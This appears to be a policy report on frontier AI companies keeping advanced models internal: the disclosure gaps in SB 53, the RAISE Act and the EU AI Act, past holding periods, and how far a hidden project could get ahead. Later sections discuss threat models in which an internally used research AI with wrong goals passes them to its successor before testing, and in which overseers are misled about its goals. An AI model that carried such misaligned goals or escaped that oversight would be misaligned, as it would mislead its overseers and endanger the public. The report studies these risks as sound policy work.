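California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on their response to the report, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper. The law's protection doesn't cover leaks to journalists, or reports that a model is surprisingly capable if nobody thinks the model is dangerous or the company's conduct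 is illegal.

### What companies have to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The state's governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which will apply from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet them.

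| Rule | What the company reports | To whom and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A transparency report on each new frontier model | The public, by the time outsiders get access | The report |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymous, combined information once a year from 2027 |
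| RAISE Act | Similar transparency reports and internal-use summaries, plus incidents within 72 hours | The public for transparency reports, and a New York State office for the rest | The transparency reports, but not the internal-use summaries |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP of training | The European Commission, within two weeks | A list of such models, without trade secrets |
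| EU code of practice | A detailed report on the model's risks | The EU's AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market | At most a summary |

Both American laws also require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties under the Californian law, two to publish documents and two to report to the state. The published documents are the framework, which describes the company's procedures, and a transparency report, which is due only when the company gives a new model to outsiders. Neither duty to publish requires a company to tell the public about a model it keeps for itself.

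The internal-use summaries reach officials before release, but the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law, along with incident reports and reports from protected employees. The exemption reduces the risk of revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A company can therefore have a model that would surprise the public, report its risks to California on time and stay within the law without anyone outside government hearing about it.

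Officials may not learn much either. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives only summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check them. A developer must consider the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state's law defines that word. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them separately, even if together they make the model much more capable. The next quarterly summary should cover the result, but it may include little about what the model can do.

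Incident reports have a different limitation, because they only come after something has gone wrong. A model that works well and harms nobody does not cause a critical safety incident, however far ahead of public models it is. The California Legislature also required a way for the public to report incidents, but people are unlikely to know about an incident with a model they have never seen.

### Projects outside the rules

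The American duties on internal use apply only to *large* frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A secret start-up with no customers would not qualify, even if it built the world's most capable model. The 10,000 H100s in the previous section would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a run that stopped sooner would fall outside both laws. Officials therefore learn mostly about companies they already know, and the rules reveal hardly anything about a private group that nobody is watching.

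New York's law does more to identify developers. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, offer or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement should name the company and, if the company is closely held, describe its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It doesn't have to describe the company's internal models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says a developer that fails to make the required reports, or makes false ones, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $3 million would buy only about 100 H100s, the fine might not deter a company with a strong reason for secrecy.

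The European notification rule would probably be a stronger check on secret projects than the American one if it covers models that stay inside the company. Its threshold is a tenth as high, and a company may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because it knows in advance how much compute it plans to use. But a provider is normally someone who puts a model on the market, which leaves the rule's coverage of internal models unclear. Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

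The case for including internal models starts from the Act's definition of "putting into service", which covers a system that a provider supplies for its own use. Kwon and Casper add that when a provider builds its model into such a system, the Act's explanatory text treats the model as if it were on the market. On this reading, most internal models that do practical work would count. But the definition applies to AI *systems*, while the notification duty applies to *models*. The explanatory text also exempts models for purely internal processes under certain conditions, although models posing a systemic risk, roughly those above the threshold, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

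The Act also excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exclusion should not cover an AI that helps develop commercial models. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a company could dispute it. The Act might not apply to a project outside Europe that never offers anything to Europeans.

Even if internal models are covered, the code of practice gives regulators less information about them than about released ones. The detailed report on a model is due when the company places the model on the market. Before that, Kwon and Casper write, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Companies that follow the code must report serious incidents at any stage, including before release, but these reports again depend on something going wrong.

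A bill in the United States Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and finished model. Kwon and Casper argue that officials can demand material only from a developer they know about, and have no reason to ask about a system that never leaves the company. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit plans for clinical trials before testing begins. In both industries, the government learns about the work well before there is a product to sell.

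More specific reports could reveal a growing gap between a company's internal and public models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies in detail what developers should disclose about internal models. They recommend reporting these models' scores on a few public tests of AI research ability, their share of the computing power the company uses to run models, and roughly how many employees have access to them. The test scores would be due with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

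These numbers would be more relevant to the secret-project argument than a summary of risks is, since a large rise in internal computing or test scores could show that a company was moving ahead of its public products. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing them might give away business secrets and encourage rivals to race harder, so they would give the public general summaries and keep the most sensitive figures for regulators or trusted outside experts. Officials would then be more likely to notice a large lead, but they could still know about it months before the public did.

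## How long AI companies have held finished systems

Companies sometimes disclose, usually long afterwards, when an AI system first worked. The *holding period* is the time from when the system first worked to its announcement. The *access delay* starts at the same point and ends when ordinary customers can use the system. It can be much longer than the holding period, because a company can announce a model and publish its test results but still refuse to sell it.

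A dash in this table marks a missing date:

| System | Working internally | First outside sign | Official announcement | General access | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring or summer 2022 | January 2023 | By 8 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 4 to 10 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | — | November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024, as a preview | Unknown |
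| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | January to April 2024 | — | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | By May 2024 | — | 14 May 2025 | — | At least 12 months, for an early version |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | — | 19 July 2025 | — | At least a few days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | — | By 8 May 2026 | Not by late June 2026 | At most 73 days |

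### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it on 14 March 2023. It therefore held the model for between 195 and 225 days, depending on when in August training ended.

Quite a few outsiders knew about the model during that time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August. In September the company showed Bill Gates a model that was almost certainly GPT-4. Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an American school exam in advanced biology, and had expected this to take two or three years. In notes quoted in Zee News' *'The Age of AI Has Begun'*, he recalled that the model answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Rumours about GPT-4 were circulating by November. On 1 February 2023, *ChatGPT is about to get even better* (Albergotti, 2023) reported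 that Microsoft's search engine Bing would start using GPT-4 within weeks.

Microsoft then gave people an early version without telling them what it was. On release day, the company confirmed that anyone who had tried the new Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used GPT-4, according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). If the holding period ended when that preview opened, it lasted 160 to 190 days. But Bing was a poor guide to the model's abilities. Fortune (2023) called the technology glitchy and said such chatbots could insist that false information was true or try to persuade users to leave their spouses.

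The starting date is also debatable, because a model can keep changing after its main training ends. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Then people rank its answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training rewards the first model for answers that would rank highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes retraining of this kind in the months after August. By its release, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer forbidden requests. The August version was therefore not ready to sell. But the abilities that would have surprised outsiders seem to have been there almost from the start, since Gates saw the biology result in September.

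Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for *Time*, that the company had just finished training a new chatbot that summer, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic kept training the spring version for a few months.

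The public first heard what Claude could do in January 2023, after an embargo on media coverage ended and people in the closed test described the model on Twitter, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations*. The date the model was finished is uncertain, so the holding period could be anywhere from just over four months, counting from the end of summer 2022, to about ten months, counting from the beginning of spring.

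A few partner companies, including the question-and-answer site Quora, had Claude for some months before Anthropic opened it to more customers on 14 March 2023, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023). Users in the United States and Britain got a public test version of the chatbot in July, with the improved Claude 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023). The access delay was 6 to 12 months if it ended with the March opening, and 10 to 16 months if it ended with the July one.

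For part of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an unreleased model that was well ahead of any public chatbot. ChatGPT astonished people that November, but it ran on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the model OpenAI had already shown Gates. The weak conclusion, that a company can be some months ahead of its own products, was true of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT.

### From Q* to o1

Rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning models circulated long before anyone outside the company could test it. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned its board about a breakthrough in a secret project called Q*, shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, noted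 that the report relied on two sources.

The project surfaced again in July 2024 under the name Strawberry (Romero, 2024, *OpenAI Project Leaked*). OpenAI also showed it to American national security officials that summer and used it to develop another model, Orion, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds*. OpenAI released the result to the public as o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Sequoia Capital's interview with three of the researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, identifies o1 as Strawberry.

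OpenAI launched o1-preview 294 days after Hetzner's article, but the system was not finished in November 2023. According to Romero, Q* was reportedly solving mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. OpenAI still had to turn that into a much more capable model, which may have taken most of the interval. Nobody outside the company knows when a version as good as o1-preview first worked, although it must have been before September 2024.

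The leak also did little to reduce the surprise. Outsiders had a code name and a claim about school mathematics, and analysts speculated wildly about the rest. Someone who took the reports seriously could have expected OpenAI to make progress in mathematical reasoning, but could not have said how much or when.

### One long hold and three shorter ones

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. The system uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests each change automatically and keeps the best ones. Google disclosed at the same time that it had spent more than a year using one of AlphaEvolve's results, a better way of assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Some version of AlphaEvolve must have worked by May 2024, which makes this the longest holding period in the table.

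However, Google did not hold the system it described in 2025 for the full year. That system ran on Gemini 2.0 models, the first of which Google launched in December 2024, so the version that improved the data centres must have used an older model. Google had also published FunSearch, an earlier system built on a similar principle, in December 2023. Outsiders knew the basic method throughout, but Google kept secret how well it worked on real problems.

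Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a more ordinary commercial model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024, which implies a wait of two to five months. If Amodei meant the upgraded version released under the same name that October, the wait was six to nine months.

OpenAI announced its olympiad model within days of getting a result. The contestants at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school pupils, sat their papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and that it did not plan to release a model of this ability for several months. Those few days measure how quickly OpenAI announced the result, not how long it had the model, which must have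 worked at least a little earlier.

The public also learned about Claude Mythos Preview well before being able to use it. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, added an early version to its public chart on 8 May, so outsiders had some measure of the model within 73 days of its first internal use. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, but the model was still not on general release when the post appeared, four months after internal use began.

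### How long is typical?

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months fits GPT-4 and most of the plausible range for the first Claude, and it overlaps with the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AlphaGo's 16 weeks are towards the short end. The wait before release was longer for AlphaEvolve and shorter for Mythos. It is reasonable to expect a known company to hold a finished major model for a few months, and a year is possible for a system it wants mainly for its own use.

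Among the general-purpose models, the holding period seems to have shortened, from about seven months for GPT-4 to less than two and a half for Mythos. This is hardly enough evidence for a trend, because it covers only a handful of models from two companies and several of the dates are uncertain by months. A change in what happens after the announcement is easier to see. OpenAI put GPT-4 on sale the day it announced the model, but in 2025 and 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced systems that the public could not yet use.

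In six of the seven cases, people could hear about the system before it was generally available. The table has no earlier sign of the seventh, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reporters learned about GPT-4 and Q* from people who knew of them, while the news in the table about AlphaEvolve, the olympiad model and Mythos came from the developers or from testers they had chosen. So early knowledge depended a good deal on the companies' willingness to talk.

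Like any list of past secrets, the table is biased because it leaves out whatever is still hidden. If a company finished a remarkable model in 2024 and has told nobody, it has already held that model for at least 21 months. The table therefore shows that companies have waited several months, but it doesn't rule out waits of years.

Among models that were released, the table may contain too many long waits, because companies choose whether to reveal when a model first worked. OpenAI presented its wait as evidence of careful testing, and Anthropic presented its own as a sacrifice for safety. A company that releases a model a month after finishing it has less to gain by publishing the date.

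The dates on which outside testers received a model give a rough check on how long the company had it before release, because the model must have existed by then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from public documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the compiling, and the person who published the list only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. According to the list, testers had GPT-4o about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one week before release.

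These are minimum waits, and the true ones could be much longer. For instance, METR received o1-preview only nine days before the launch, although OpenAI had shown the underlying technology to officials during the summer. The version a tester receives may also differ from the one the company sells. The companies did not release these systems immediately, but this list is not enough to establish whether the typical wait is one month or six.

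### Why companies wait

OpenAI held GPT-4 for more than six months after training to make it safer, according to its *Our approach to AI safety*. The company did most of this work itself. Outside testing of recent models has taken much less time. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of testing times. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The European code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most serious risks. Following this advice would add about a month, so outside testing alone would not explain a half-year hold.

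The *GPT-4 System Card* also gives "acceleration risk" as one reason for the six months of work before release, meaning that a release could set off a race in which companies lower their safety standards. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that a quieter announcement and a further six months' delay would both slow it down, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

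Amodei worried in 2022 that releasing Claude could likewise set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He repeated the point in a February 2026 podcast, reported by NDTV, saying an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. The race began anyway once ChatGPT came out. Anthropic explained in March 2023 that it had started to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT's launch thus removed much of the reason for holding Claude back, which suggests that a company withholding a model to avoid a race will probably release it once a rival has started one.

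A developer may also keep a model hidden to protect its methods. Competitors can collect a released model's answers and train their own model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*, but they cannot do this with a model they have no access to. The developer can still distil its own hidden model and sell the smaller, cheaper version. Customers then regularly get new products, so the company does not look secretive.

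Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. As models become better at AI research, a company gives up more by using its chips to sell access. Embargoes and publishing schedules, like those that held up news of AlphaGo and the first Claude, are a smaller cause of delay.

Governments have recently begun to delay releases too. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the American government used export controls to delay the release of Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It suggests that the export controls may also have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable, but not its development. These delays depend on officials, so a company's past practice is a poor guide to how long they will last.

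### Why they stop waiting

Money is the main pressure to release systems sooner. Perrigo estimates that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, billions of dollars. By 2024 the company had about 500 people and had raised more than $7 billion. Amodei expected the cost of training a frontier model to rise from about $1 billion that year to about $10 billion for the next generation. A company with costs that high has to show investors either revenue or an impressive model, and doing either shortens the holding period.

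A large technology company with profits from other products can afford to wait longer. That probably helps explain why the longest hold in the table was Google's, for AlphaEvolve. The system saved Google computing power from the day its result went into the data centres, so it was useful to the company without having any customers.

Recruitment has a similar effect, because good researchers want credit for their work and want to join the company that appears to be ahead. When OpenAI announced the olympiad result, it had no product to sell, but it could claim a gold medal. An announcement like this ends the holding period but not the access delay. Competition for staff also spreads knowledge more directly, because employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

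### What AI researchers expect

The record so far comes mostly from models that earned money by serving customers. Models that can do AI research might be worth more to a company when used internally. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies. They asked what companies would do with models able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development.

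Twenty of the 25 answered this question clearly. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers. Some of those six thought, for example, that Meta would behave differently from OpenAI because it has traditionally published its models.

The interviewers counted how many conversations contained each argument:

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
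|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, including the risk of copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Customers know more about their own fields | 4 |
| | | The knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

To illustrate the argument about computing power, one former employee of a frontier company gave a rough example in which $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. In that case, a company would make far more by using its chips for research than by renting the model out at around the cost of the computing. However, a start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because the companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and need growing revenue to do it.

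Both arguments can be right at different times. A company that needs cash this year has to sell something, even if research would pay better in the long run. It can do both by selling a weaker, distilled model and keeping the best one for its own research, as several participants expected.

The percentages deserve little weight as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, so the group was probably more interested in the subject than AI researchers in general. They used the AI model Claude to sort the answers into categories. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies' or governments' own use. This claim is broader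 than the one behind the 50 per cent, which may explain part of the difference.

The participants generally used "internal" to mean that the public would have no access, so their answers are mainly about the delay before public access. The half who expected internal use did not necessarily expect the government to be excluded or the model's existence to be kept secret from the public.

### The dispute over withholding

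Developers defend restricted release as a way to find dangers before many people can exploit them. A company can give selected partners access to a model, watch for problems and fix them. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in software, the partners can repair their systems before attackers get it. The company can also expand access later, without having to withdraw a model that is already public.

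Kokotajlo's case against secret training, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is mainly about who would check the most powerful systems. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the newest AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks a group that small would probably end up wrongly believing that its AI systems had the goals their makers intended. Even if the systems behaved as intended, the group would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

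Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he feared that openness would cause a race, and that a careless or power-hungry competitor would win it. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can in any case, so secrecy gains little. This conflicts in part with the view of OpenAI's forecasters, who in 2022 or early 2023 expected a quieter launch to slow the race. Both views could be right if competitors had room to speed up then and have little left now, but Kokotajlo doesn't measure how hard they are already trying.

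Kokotajlo's proposals would shorten the holding period while still allowing an access delay. Once a company's systems reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would publish its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. It would also publish a *safety case*, a structured argument that its systems are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. The finished model's weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not copy it. Kokotajlo thinks these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases. He accepts that some bad actors would learn certain things sooner, though he expects foreign governments to find out anyway through spying.

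*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to the access delay itself. The paper considers an AI that can do AI research on its own and that its developer uses only internally. That AI helps build a more capable successor, whose goals depend on its own. If the first AI's goals are wrong, the successor has already inherited the mistake by the time anyone tests it for public release, so the test comes too late to prevent the worst outcome. The delay also gives the developer more time to move ahead while everyone else judges AI by older models.

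The post recommends delaying a public release only if the company also slows down development and its own use of the model. By that standard, the post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It rates the catastrophic risk from models at Mythos's level as quite low. Someone who thinks such a model could seriously help attackers would reach a different conclusion, and the post agrees that a delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term.

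The argument gets stronger as models do more of the AI research before their public release. When OpenAI held GPT-4 and Anthropic held the first Claude, neither model could do AI research on its own, so their internal use could hardly have shaped a successor's goals in this way. Strawberry may be an early, weak example of a case where the argument applies, since OpenAI was using it to develop Orion before either was public.

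According to the post, perhaps the biggest drawback of public release is that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors could use the model for their own research or distil it, which would bring forward dangerous systems and reduce the leading company's advantage. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which might reduce this drawback while keeping the models available to everyone else.

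The writer thinks releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. A few companies with access to Mythos may learn a great deal about it, but they can't make voters and politicians familiar with what it does. The writer therefore suggests that developers release any model nearly or fully able to automate AI research publicly *before* using it for their own research. A company that did this would give its competitors the model by the time it started using it itself. Competitive advantage came up as a reason to keep such models internal in 12 of the 25 interviews in Field and colleagues' study, so few companies are likely to adopt the rule unless their rivals have to follow it too.

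## How far ahead of its rivals a hidden project can get

Secrecy alone does not make a release surprising. Suppose a company finishes a model six months before any rival can match it, then keeps it secret and unchanged for those six months while the rivals go on working. By release day the lead is gone, and outsiders see a model about as good as the others. Premise 5 requires a project that is still well ahead when the public first sees its system.

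Rivals can catch up without learning any secrets, because they are working on the same problems. American companies had already found some of the efficiency methods that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in 2024 and 2025, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. DeepSeek found these methods independently, since the American companies had kept them secret.

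Rivals also pick up hints before a release. OpenAI published a paper on rewarding models for individual reasoning steps and hired the researcher Noam Brown well before it released o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that both pointed towards reasoning models. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer. Once a product is out, competitors can study it, distil it and hire people who built it.

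To stay ahead, a project has to keep improving its system while hiding it. How far ahead it gets depends on how fast it progresses compared with its rivals.

### From months to index points

How far ahead a six-month lead puts a project depends on how much AI improves in six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures that improvement by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

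Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a six-month lead is worth about 7 points. For comparison, it puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at about 8 points. A hidden system with that lead would be a good upgrade, but informed outsiders would probably have expected something close to it.

The lead grows if the project improves faster than the rest of the field. Let the project start level with the best public model and improve *k* times as fast. After *t* years, its lead is (*k* − 1) × 14.5 × *t* points:

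| Speed inside the project | Lead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Three times as fast | 7 | 14.5 | 29 |

At triple speed, the project gains about 22 points in six months while the best public model gains about 7. The difference of 14.5 points equals a year of ordinary progress, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. A release that far ahead would be a surprise, but the project would have to keep up the triple speed for the whole six months.

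The scores used in this arithmetic are imprecise. Epoch gives GPT-5 a range of 146 to 158 points and GPT-5.5 a range of 155 to 166, so a single model's 7-point lead could be partly measurement error. The practical value of a point also varies, so seven points might make a model useful for a job it could not do before, or might hardly matter.

### How quickly followers have caught up

Epoch compares the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best *open-weight* models, whose numbers anyone can download. It also compares American models with Chinese ones:

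| Follower | Leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, earlier estimate | Closed models | 3 months on average, about 7 points |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Closed models | 4 months on average, 8 points |
| Chinese models since 2023 | American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 130 days between releases |

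The Chinese lag is longer partly because it was measured over a longer period, which includes the 14-month gap. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

Four months of progress at the usual rate would be about 5 points, so the 8-point gap looks too large. One reason is that scores jump when companies release new models instead of rising steadily. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and left Kimi nearly 8 points behind the best model.

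Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. For reasoning models, they count 8.5 months from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. The original R1 appeared after about four months but was still 12 points behind on their scale. For agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each generation of models.

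Three generations are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are weak. Developers can train specifically for public benchmarks. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis scale, but the newsletter's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. The followers may therefore be further behind in practical use than in benchmark scores.

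These lags also measure the time between releases. If an American company held its model for four months before release and the follower released its own as soon as it was ready, a public lag of four months means the follower is eight months behind what the company has internally. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months.

Extra computing power may explain more of the leaders' advantage than secret methods do. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs. It concludes that a developer is unlikely to stay ahead without rapidly growing access to compute. This makes a long lead especially hard for a private group that has to hide its chips.

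The same paper found differences of up to 61 times in how much compute developers need to reach a given ability. If methods improve threefold a year, a factor of 61 equals nearly four years of progress. But this is the largest difference in the data, so it doesn't measure the best developer's lead over the second best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether cheaper models can catch up with expensive ones, acknowledges that a frontier company might stop its innovations from spreading. This would slow the followers down, but they would still catch up eventually if the field kept making some shared progress.

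### Methods that nobody outside has seen

After September 2024, the followers in the table knew that a reasoning model worked, and they could ask it questions and compare their own attempts with it. Rivals of a wholly hidden project have none of this help and may not know that the method is worth looking for.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how people break performance records, compared periods when participants could see the current best solution with periods when they could not. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records in the open periods. If AI research works similarly, hiding a system slows rivals considerably. The hidden project's researchers can still read everything their rivals publish, so secrecy slows them much less.

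Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple model of catching up. A follower's monthly progress is the sum of two terms:

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, and it shrinks as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and *δ* is about 0.11, so diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

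A wholly hidden leader would pass nothing to its rivals through diffusion. Without diffusion, and with Gan's other numbers unchanged, a follower would take about 20 months to catch up. Secrecy helps the leader in this model, but compute can matter more. Even with diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario and fitted the diffusion rate to them, so none of these figures measures real companies.

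In cryptography, one method stayed hidden for much longer. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. Some differences between the results appear more often than chance would predict, and this pattern reveals information about the key.

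IBM chose the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA also knew of the attack, and IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. Academics learned about it when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own discovery in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's. Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, confirmed IBM's earlier discovery in 1994.

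A product can be public for years without revealing the idea behind it. The design of DES was public the whole time. Critics noticed that nobody would explain its tables and suspected a deliberate weakness, but they did not work out the attack the tables were there to stop.

But a secret lead in AI would probably last far less than sixteen years. Few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas thousands of well-paid people now look for better ways to train models. Even in cryptography, academics rediscovered the principle of public-key encryption about six years after GCHQ discovered it. IBM could also benefit from its secret without revealing it, while an AI company has to show customers what a better method can do to earn money from it.

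### DeepSeek: a surprise without a secret

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day. To many people, an unknown company seemed to have suddenly almost matched OpenAI.

DeepSeek had hidden very little. Its owner, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, used AI to trade shares and had been buying chips for years. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had that many chips, all of them large technology firms. In a 2023 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how High-Flyer had built up its supply of chips and said that DeepSeek was trying to build AGI.

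The technical work was public too. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 that December, with papers explaining the methods that made them cheap to train. In November 2024, it let people try a preview of R1. Anyone who had followed these releases knew that a capable Chinese laboratory had a working reasoning model.

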